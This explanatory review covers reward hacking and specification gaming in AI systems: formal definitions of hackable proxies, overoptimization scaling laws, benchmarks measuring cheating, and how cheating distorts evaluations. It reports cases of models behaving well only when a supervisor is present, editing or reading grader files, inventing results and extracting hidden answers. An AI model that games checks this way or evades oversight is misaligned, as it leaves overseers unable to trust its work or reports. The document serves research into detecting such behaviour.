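Models of every size did well on Distributional Shift. The clearest suboptimal solution appeared in Island Navigation, where the agent loses a point for each step and the episode ends when it reaches either the goal or the water. The three smaller models learned to head for the water, apparently treating it as the goal. Drowning after two steps scores −2, which is better than the −50 for wandering for 50 steps but much worse than the roughly 46 for reaching the goal.

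Suppose two attempts end in drowning and score −2 and −3, while two others wander and score −50 each. The average is about −26, so training encourages both drownings. If one of the wandering attempts had reached the goal, the average would be about −2, and training would encourage that success far more than any other attempt. But a model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts has a success in only 4% of groups of four, and if it never succeeds, the 50 points at the goal have no effect. One of the three runs with the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal.

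In Boat Race, the trained models settled on the loop. The two larger ones earned about 22 points, with a hidden score near zero. In Absent Supervisor, two of the three runs with the 7-billion model reached a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, which is what an agent would get by always taking the shortcut. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. An agent that always takes the shortcut cannot average a reward above 35, because the goal is worth 50 and it loses 30 in the half of episodes where the supervisor is present. The largest model had therefore probably learned to avoid the shortcut when the supervisor was present and use it otherwise. This strategy earns more reward, and a supervisor would never catch it. The 14-billion run stopped before training had fully settled.

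Çağatan and Zhao attribute all these failures to too little exploration. In their view, a language model is competent enough to find a rewarding habit at once, and training locks it in before the model has tried anything better. This explanation fits Island Navigation, where a much higher reward was available, but it fits the other two worlds poorly because the fault there lies in the reward. Laps earn no more than the loop, and when the supervisor is absent, the safe route earns slightly less than the shortcut, so a model that had explored both options in either world would have had no reason to change.

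The same distinction may explain why their remedies failed. They tried the following:

- an algorithm that compared individual moves made from the same position, instead of whole episodes;
- a prompt that urged the model to visit new areas and question the obvious move;
- a record of the last ten steps instead of two;
- a bonus for randomness in the model's choice of words.

The prompt delayed the unsafe habit in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. A small randomness bonus changed little, and one ten times larger made the text incoherent. Varying the wording at random is also different from trying another route, which takes several consistent moves in a row.

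Training on the reward also improved the hidden score, though less than it improved the reward. This contradicts the study's claim that the hidden score failed to improve. By the study's own figures, the 7-billion-parameter model's hidden score in Absent Supervisor rose from −56 before training to about 10 after the two successful runs, and in Boat Race it rose from −23 to about zero.

### Good behaviour that depends on a mistake

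In Safe Interruptibility, the agent has to pass a tile that halts it half the time. The designers want it to accept this and leave alone the button that disables the tile. Qwen3 Thinking left the button alone and got a hidden score of 41.3, but its reasoning traces show that it did so because it misunderstood the tile. It took the letter "I" on the tile for an item to collect, walked onto it and, once halted, concluded that it must have picked the item up.

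In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a related possibility, which they called suboptimality alignment. A learned system that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own may have the wrong goal but still behave as its designers want, because an error or limitation keeps it from pursuing that goal effectively. Suppose the bed scheduler aims only for a low recorded wait, but wrongly predicts that the computer rejects double bookings. It will give patients real beds. If further training corrects the prediction, the scheduler's behaviour will get worse. It will start to enter double bookings, although its goal has not changed.

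Qwen3 Thinking's case is similar because its good result depended on a misreading, so the result doesn't show that a model that reads the grid correctly would behave as well. But the study doesn't establish that Qwen3 Thinking had a goal that conflicted with being halted. If it had understood the tile, it might have pressed the button or walked on anyway. Researchers could find out by rerunning the test with the symbols explained. They would need more than the hidden score, because it leaves out the episodes in which the agent was halted, and a model that pressed the button could also score about 40.

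### Whether approximate success is enough

Maier and colleagues draw a much more general conclusion from imperfect training. They call the common belief that a trained model actually optimises the objective its developers specified the "objective satisfaction assumption". Strictly, this belief is true only if no other function would meet the objective better across all the situations in which the model is used. Because models, data and computing time are finite, a better function almost certainly exists. They infer that developers cannot reliably install an intended goal, however well they specify it.

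Their premise is sound, but the inference is incomplete, because the three errors establish only that some shortfall exists, not that it is large or dangerous. Approximate success is enough for most engineering purposes. A straight line can't match *y = x²* exactly over any interval, yet its error may be well within what the application tolerates. Likewise, a hospital wants short waits and suitable beds, and doesn't need proof that no other schedule could save another second.

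A shortfall is also weak evidence about a model's goal, since it can come from miscounting, as in the lava world, or from a wrong goal, as in CoinRun.

Maier and colleagues argue that stronger optimisation can turn a small mismatch between a proxy and the true objective into a large failure. They acknowledge that optimising the proxy remains useful if extreme values of the mismatch are rarer than extreme values of what the designers want, but they consider this unlikely for general-purpose systems and impossible to confirm in advance. They therefore recommend limiting optimisation, for example by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model. Doing so deliberately increases two of the three errors they began with, so their case for it rests much more on flaws in the objective than on imperfect training.

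The argument that approximate success is good enough has limits. An average can hide errors that all fall on one group, as with the dialysis patients. A model that makes ten million decisions and gets 0.001% of them wrong still makes 100 mistakes, which is acceptable for misplaced pillows but not for fatal doses. Training also sometimes fails to achieve even approximate success, as with the models that learned to drown. A developer who relies on approximate success has to say how large an error is tolerable, for whom, and by what measure. The hospital could set such a limit on the hours that patients spend in the corridor.

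## How a reward signal comes to be gamed

The models that found a poor solution would have earned more reward from a better search. But when the reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want, a better search can also produce a worse result. The standard example is a boat race.

In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI described an agent it had trained by reinforcement learning to play the computer game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI assumed the score would still reflect the aim of finishing.

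The CoastRunners agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. In the small Boat Race world, shuttling across one arrow only matched the score for driving laps. Because circling in CoastRunners scored higher than completing the course, more thorough training would have made the agent more likely to find that strategy.

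DeepMind (2020) classes the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward, which rewards steps towards a goal to help an agent learn before it has ever reached the goal. Such rewards can change which behaviour earns the most unless they are potential-based. In a potential-based scheme, every position has a fixed value, and the agent receives the change in value as it moves. If the value is the number of metres completed, a boat gains 100 points by advancing 100 metres and loses them by drifting back. A full circle therefore earns nothing, whereas the targets gave points on every pass.

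### Where proxy and objective part

Designers choose a proxy because it agrees with the true objective on the behaviour they have in mind. For example, someone trying to win a boat race passes more targets the further they get along the course, so points are a fair measure of how well people race. A training algorithm is not limited to the behaviour its designers had in mind, and it strengthens whatever scored well, without information about why. Both the proxy and the objective improve while they agree, but behaviour can also score well because it departs from the objective. The bed scheduler's false bookings score better than real ones because nobody has to leave a bed first.

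Wang and colleagues call their general account of this the proxy compression hypothesis. What people want from an answer has many aspects, such as truth, tone and safety, and a reward compresses them into one number. Very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can then get the same score. Equal scores alone would not lead training to favour the fabrication, so the hypothesis also depends on a difference in difficulty. A model that can produce a sound proof once in 50 attempts, but a convincing fake almost every time, gets far more reward from fakes. Wang and colleagues add that models and their evaluators adapt to each other during training, which can entrench a blind spot instead of removing it.

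At one point they call reward hacking the inevitable consequence of optimising under such compression. The mathematical results support something weaker.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. Let *J(π)* be the average total reward of policy *π*. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy, from *π* to *π′*, raises the proxy and lowers the true reward:

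*J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)*

If the available policies contain no such pair, the proxy is unhackable. The definition concerns what could happen, whatever path the training takes.

Suppose a robot can clean a kitchen and a bedroom. A clean kitchen is worth 2 to the owner and a clean bedroom 1, but the proxy reward is 1 for each. If the robot cleans each room either every day or never, it has four possible policies.

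| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 2 |

The proxy gives the same reward for either room, although their true rewards differ. If the robot's choice of rooms is fixed, the proxy is unhackable, because no change raises it while lowering the true reward. It becomes hackable if the robot can decide by chance each day. Cleaning only the kitchen, on half the days, earns an average of 1 in true reward and 0.5 from the proxy. Cleaning only the bedroom, on 80% of days, earns an average of 0.8 from both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

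The owner can't fix this by adjusting the rewards slightly. If the robot cleans the kitchen with probability *p* and the bedroom with probability *q*, the true reward is *2p + q*. If a proxy rewards the two rooms in any ratio other than 2 to 1, some trade between kitchen days and bedroom days will raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The only unhackable proxies are those that use exactly that ratio and one that gives no reward.

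Skalse and colleagues proved that the same holds in any environment with finitely many situations and actions. When all stochastic policies are considered, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The proof relies on the fact, visible in the example, that average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation.

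Restricting the policies helps only if the restriction is severe. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help. Both sets still let the agent vary every probability a little, which is enough for the proof to apply. For a finite list of policies, such as the four in the table, Skalse and colleagues found that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) made a small correction to this result, which fails if the policies all lie on a single line, as any two policies do. In that case, any proxy that ranks one policy above another either matches the true ranking completely or reverses it.

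The guarantee is only that a safe proxy exists, so designers may still choose an unsafe one. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen are equally valuable to clean. Rewarding a robot for the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Designers can at least check a proxy when the list of options is short. If the hospital limited its scheduler to 20 approved schedules, the staff could compare the recorded wait with the real one for all 190 pairs.

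The bed scheduler also learns in a simulator, which can mislead it even if the reward is right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulator exploitable if one policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, and that limiting the choice to a finite list of policies no longer guarantees a way to avoid it.

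A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of even one pair of policies, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this is too restrictive and that a definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards that were never related to the objective. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. In 2022 they judged that developers had usually been able to avoid hacking with some care. In practice, the theorem means that the proxy alone can seldom ensure safety, so developers have to limit what the system can do or how strongly training optimises the proxy.

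### How far a reward model can be pushed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as a model is optimised harder against a proxy for it. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and its scores counted as the true reward. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest.

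They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. If every answer is 20 times as probable as before, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the true reward:

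*best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)*

*reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)*

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and its data. In the first curve, *a·d* is the gain from choosing better answers, and *b·d²* is a loss that starts smaller than the gain but grows faster. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the true reward rises to 2.5 at *d* = 5 and falls back to zero at *d* = 10. Beyond that, the true reward is lower than it was before optimisation. These constants make the arithmetic easy but are not realistic, because best-of-*n* sampling would need about 200 billion answers to reach *d* = 5. Gao and colleagues sampled up to 60,000 answers, where *d* is about 3.2.

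The second curve bends more gently. It peaks where log *d* equals *a/b* − 1, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, compared with twice the distance for best-of-*n*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when *d* = 2.7 and reaches zero when *d* = 7.4. Distances are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves a model much further for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues also doubted that the second formula holds very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

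The researchers chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain why true reward falls as the proxy score keeps rising. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average in true reward. Noise accounts for the other point, but a higher proxy score still predicts a better answer. The fall must come from another kind of error, such as a reward model that systematically overrates certain answers.

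Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these algorithms, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The paper measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

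Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data helped, but not by a simple rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, they proved a ceiling on the improvement:

*gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))*

Here *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons between answers, and *p* is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question. If *σ* and *p* are both 1, the ceiling with 1,000 comparisons stops rising once the divergence reaches 7.6, at a gain of 3.9. Using a million comparisons raises the ceiling to 5.4, a 38% increase for a thousand times the data.

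Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, smaller models as proxies, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward grew roughly with √(log *M*), as predicted. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to *M* or to its square root did not fit. Aouad and colleagues selected from answers that a fixed model had already written and did not train a model against the proxy, so they have not retested Gao's reinforcement-learning curve.

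The theory explains why a gain would level off but not why it would reverse. In the constructions behind the proofs, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward from the available data, and optimising harder against such an estimate does no harm on average. The fall in Gao's experiments therefore suggests that real reward models give too high a score to answers unlike those in their training data. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation. A reward model is itself a learned model, and optimisation takes it outside its training distribution.

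### Sudden collapse and its precursors

True reward turns down gradually in Gao's curves, but it can also collapse suddenly. In 2022, Pan and colleagues wrote imperfect rewards by hand for several environments. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising these proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some runs, the proxy and true rewards both rose at first as the agents became better at earning the proxy, but then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

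A steady increase in the strength of optimisation can make gaming suddenly common. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence multiplies the initial probability of each behaviour by *e* raised to the power *βr*, where *r* is its reward and *β* the strength of optimisation, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose the bed scheduler initially makes false bookings in one attempt in 1,000, and these score 1 point more than anything else. At *β* = 3, false bookings make up 2% of attempts, which a tester could easily miss. They make up 52% at *β* = 7 and 96% at *β* = 10.

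A more capable model does not always game its reward more. When Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. They tested only these two sizes. The larger model may also have had no advantage because both models could find the reward model's errors, whereas some exploits in a game or a computer system take skill to find.

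Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for warning signs that appear before the true reward collapses. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete set that could be fooled in three ways, and a complete set of tests measured the true reward. The true score peaked at 49% around step 100 and then dropped to 12%, while the proxy score reached 86%. By the end, about 65% of solutions were hacks, defined as scoring at least 80% on the proxy and less than 10% on the complete tests.

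At intervals during training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model fixed solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. Two other models graded the replies. The model began to answer these questions well in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103, while sustained hacking began only at step 164. The researchers call the combined ability proxy reward internalisation. The first part is ordinary programming competence, so its early appearance is weak evidence about hacking, while the third is closer to a real precursor.

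The combined score also helped predict later hacking in a way that the current rate of hacking did not. Some versions of the model hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score, and 20 steps later they hacked 37% of the time. Versions that hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score were hacking only 25% of the time after the same number of steps.

The researchers then changed the reward partway through training, when the model was hacking about 40% of the time. When they blocked two of the three exploits, the remaining one soon accounted for 85% to 91% of hacks. When they instead based the reward on the complete tests, hacking fell to 3%, but the score for understanding the exploits hardly changed. After they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

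The score therefore measures readiness, and a model can score highly without cheating. A programmer who knows how to fool a test can use that knowledge to write a better test. The method also relied on a collection of known hacks, which a developer facing an unknown exploit would not have.

The score also tracked behaviour outside programming. Beigi and colleagues tested each saved version of the model on the open questions from Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code. Versions with higher scores gave more misaligned answers, and high scores appeared about 45 steps before misalignment rose, so they propose the score as a possible early warning of broader misalignment. They caution that this result is a correlation across versions of the model and that their experiments do not prove that this ability is the only cause of hacking.

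### Loopholes in written rules

Like reward signals, laws and contracts reward or penalise measurable things and leave part of their purpose unstated. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated regulatory environments to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning would exploit this. For 32, they took real rules and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved the planted loopholes to invented worlds.

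The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second model translated the plan into permitted actions, worked out the results and scored them. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the simulation added a rule against it before the next round.

On the 32 real sets of rules, the trained model found loopholes matching 61.25% of the removed amendments, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched a removed amendment. In one environment, a traveller earned points for reaching a destination cheaply. The model's plan included hidden-city ticketing, or booking a cheaper flight that continues past the destination and getting off early. The plan also included taking only carry-on luggage and keeping frequent flyer accounts off such bookings. It matched nine of the ten amendments.

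Liu and colleagues compared this with three methods that used the same number of attempts but did not train the model. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent attempts | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules added | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
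| Prompts improved by trial and selection | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real rules, but the model found more than half of the loopholes in them without it. In the invented worlds, two other methods did better. The real loopholes came from news reports, forums and policy documents, so the model may have read about many of them in its original training text. The experiment shows that a request to maximise a score can draw out such strategies, but it is weaker evidence that training discovers them from scratch.

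Models often refused when the researchers asked outright for loopholes, but almost never when the task was to score well, even though the resulting plans exploited the same gaps. In five environments that ran for 100 rounds, new loopholes kept accumulating as earlier ones were closed one at a time. Later plans often kept the old mechanism but reworded it to comply with the new rules.

All this happened in a simulation. A language model judged which strategies matched which amendments, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real damage.

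### Three targets

A system can game a learned reward model, an automatic test, or the machinery that records the score.

| Target | What goes wrong | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | It overrates some kinds of answer | A confident but wrong answer about a dose | A rater who can check the content |
| Automatic test | It covers only part of the task | A program that passes because it has memorised the expected answers | A more complete test kept out of training |
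| Recording machinery | The record no longer reflects what happened | A bed entered as free while a patient is in it | A separate record that the system can't alter |

A reward model's errors are usually a matter of degree. For example, if it scores pompous answers somewhat too high, training makes answers somewhat more pompous. More ratings from competent people reduce these errors, but with diminishing returns, which Aouad and colleagues measured.

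A test applies the same rule every time, so a trick that works once keeps working. This consistency makes the change in behaviour sharper, but it also gives developers a specific flaw to find and fix. The CoastRunners score is an example, because the game counted the targets correctly but used a flawed rule to convert them into points.

If a model tampers with its scoring system, its score no longer depends at all on how well it does the task. A model that rewrites a test file can get full marks for an empty answer, however hard the task is.

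The boundary between the last two targets is not always clear. One trick in the study by Beigi and colleagues was to return an object that evaluates as equal to anything, so that the test's own comparison succeeds. Another was to tamper with a configuration file of the program that runs the tests. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the usual distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward could in principle penalise every observable form of tampering. The bed scheduler is hard to classify because it only uses its normal permission to enter beds in the computer, but those entries also determine its reward.

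The distinction is still useful because access matters so much to the third target. If the hospital computed waiting times from sensors that the scheduler could not write to, false bookings would not increase the scheduler's reward, however long it trained. Restricting write access in this way would not stop a language model from giving a persuasive wrong answer, because its task is to write answers.

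Capability probably affects how a model games its reward, but gaming does not always follow the order Wang and colleagues describe. In their account, models first exploit superficial features of an answer, then the surrounding system as they become more capable. In Countdown-Code, where models could edit their own test, two small models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

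## Reward hacking in current models

Researchers could count cheats exactly in Countdown-Code, but few tasks allow this. A published rate of reward hacking therefore depends on both the model and how the researchers looked for cheating.

### Ways of catching a cheat

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares three methods of detecting reward hacking. It uses programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection, set up so that an agent can easily cheat, for example by copying the expected answers into its program or editing the files that test it.

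| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests, which the agent never sees | Programs that handle only the visible cases | Cheating by an agent whose program also happens to be right |
| A comparison of the test files before and after | Any change to those files | Memorised answers, which leave the files alone |
| A language model that judges the agent's work | Tricks that nobody listed in advance | Disguised or borderline cases |

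Held-out tests also flag honest programs that contain a bug. Gabor and colleagues checked all three methods against human review. The judge did very well on clear-cut cases, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly. The researchers saw explicit cheating by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4. They also saw misaligned behaviour in Google's Gemini CLI.

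Looking for reward hacking only among suspiciously high scores misses the attempts that fail. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first looked for cheating among runs in which OpenAI's o3 had scored anomalously high (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). Its staff then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating, and found far more, because many attempts had failed. On other tasks, where scores cannot exceed 1, METR used a second model to flag suspicious runs. The score search and the second model both raised a great many false alarms.

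Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, counted a program as a hack only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the ordinary test, and failed a stricter test that blocks those tricks. They required all three to avoid false alarms, because a trick in the code may never run and a program can fail the stricter test for an innocent reason. The count leaves out hacks that use any other trick, and it ignores the test answers that some of their models memorised.

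### Thirteen models on longer tasks

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution. The system recorded every command the model ran and every file it opened. Fixed rules then sorted suspicious behaviour into six categories, including tampering with the scoring program and inventing an intermediate result to skip a step.

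In one task, o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers. It found the answers in a file the grader used and copied them. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its performance. It read the checking program, found that the program never loaded the model, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

In guidance published in November 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, defines cheating in evaluations, for the purpose of measurement, as any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. o3's solution counts as cheating under this definition, although a critic could call it efficient because nobody had told the model to leave the grader's file alone. The definition is the right test of whether a score measures what the evaluator thinks it does, but a rate based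 on it does not show how often a model knowingly breaks rules.

Thaman also built harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. The table gives the percentage of runs with an exploit for seven of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
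| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The rate of reward hacking rose on the harder tasks for all 13 models, although the increases for the two Claude models were too small to be significant individually. A typical honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. Thaman concludes that models cheat more as honest work takes more effort relative to the shortcut. The rate also jumped when a chain reached a fifth step, the first whose result the model could not check itself.

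Ability alone does not explain why exploit rates differ between models. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks, 88.5%, without a recorded exploit, while o3 completed 87.9%. Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but V3 then learned mainly from examples and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because everything after pretraining differed, but it agrees with *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). That paper found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate of specification gaming, and that Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models the lowest.

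Thaman read 50 flagged runs and found three false alarms, then read 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits. With a sample this small, there would be about a one in 20 chance of finding none even if 6% of unflagged runs contained an exploit. Thaman also reports rates as low as 0.4% for one type of task, but under the design he describes, a single exploit there would give a rate of at least 1%, so it is safest to read such small percentages as "rare".

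### A public ranking, and what it leaves open

The company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. According to iAfrica, which relayed a TechCrunch report, the tracker measured reward hacking over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Gray Swan (2026) gives a slightly lower minimum in its own announcement, which reports a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

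Gray Swan sells safety testing, monitoring and protection, and its customers include AI developers of the kind it ranks. It says it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has published a policy on conflicts of interest. It also releases the results for others to examine, which is a better safeguard than a policy, but it still gains when buyers take these risks seriously.

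The gap between cheating rates of 0.8% and 62.8% is too wide to be chance if each model made more than a few attempts. The models must have made several attempts per scenario, because 0.8% of 25 scenarios is less than one. But repeated attempts only give a more precise rate for the same 25 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of all the situations in which a model could cheat, a model that never cheated in any of them might still cheat in up to 11% of all such situations. A sample of 25 would miss that 11% about one time in 20.

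The real uncertainty is larger, because nobody can sample loopholes at random, and designers build scenarios around the ones they know or can imagine. Developers can also train their models on a public benchmark, or on similar tasks, which lowers the rate of reward hacking on that benchmark without necessarily lowering it elsewhere.

Measured rates of reward hacking in earlier Claude models depend heavily on the test. Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploit on Thaman's standard tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, reports much higher figures for its successors. METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs of Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and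 the auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The models, tests and definitions differ, so the figures do not form a trend, and a customer could not have predicted one of these results from another.

Rogero also found conflicting evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor's comparison suggested that they do, except among GPT models. A benchmark of impossible tasks suggested the same, except among Claude models, but a benchmark of long programming projects suggested the opposite. Thaman's explanation could account for all of these results. Capability makes exploits easier to find but also makes honest solutions easier, and the balance differs from task to task.

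### What gaming does to measurement

According to NIST, when a model games an evaluation, the evaluation may not measure the ability it was built to measure, and models that follow the evaluator's intent are at a disadvantage. METR encountered the first problem in June 2026, when it tried to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Because of the cheating, METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways. This horizon, METR's main measure, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

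| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The same results can give such different answers because the success rate depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the five cheating attempts are excluded. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Excluding those attempts removes most of the evidence about the hardest tasks if the model cheats mainly on those, which is why METR's middle interval is so wide.

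METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Cheating therefore made METR, the outside evaluator, more dependent on OpenAI's own numbers. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

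Many other benchmarks are open to the same problem. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing its tasks. Run on ten popular benchmarks for agents, BenchJack found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of them, the exploit earned a nearly perfect score without solving a single task.

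BenchJack had instructions to cheat, so these results show how the benchmarks can be exploited, not how models normally behave. The paper also cites a case where ordinary use exposed a flaw. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's recorded history. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%.

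A study of science questions shows most clearly how reward hacking damages fair comparison. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers that models had reached by a shortcut, such as a numerical search or a guess, instead of the reasoning the question was meant to test. One question asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the size of the primes, then tried nearby ones until a set gave the right product.

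Such shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, and 37.4% of solutions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of expert questions. Across the models tested, they accounted for between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers counted as correct. GPT-5.5 was marked correct on 48.1% of questions and Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on 46.9%. After the researchers removed answers reached by shortcuts, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and Kimi-K3 scored 41.7%.

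Human experts marked 300 solutions to check these figures, and the automatic judge found only 61% of the shortcuts the experts confirmed. The judge in EvilGenie did much better, probably because an edited test file is easier to recognise than a missing step in a derivation. Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because their judge missed so many shortcuts, although it also flagged some solutions that the experts had accepted. Only one expert labelled each solution, so the study gives little idea of how often experts would disagree.

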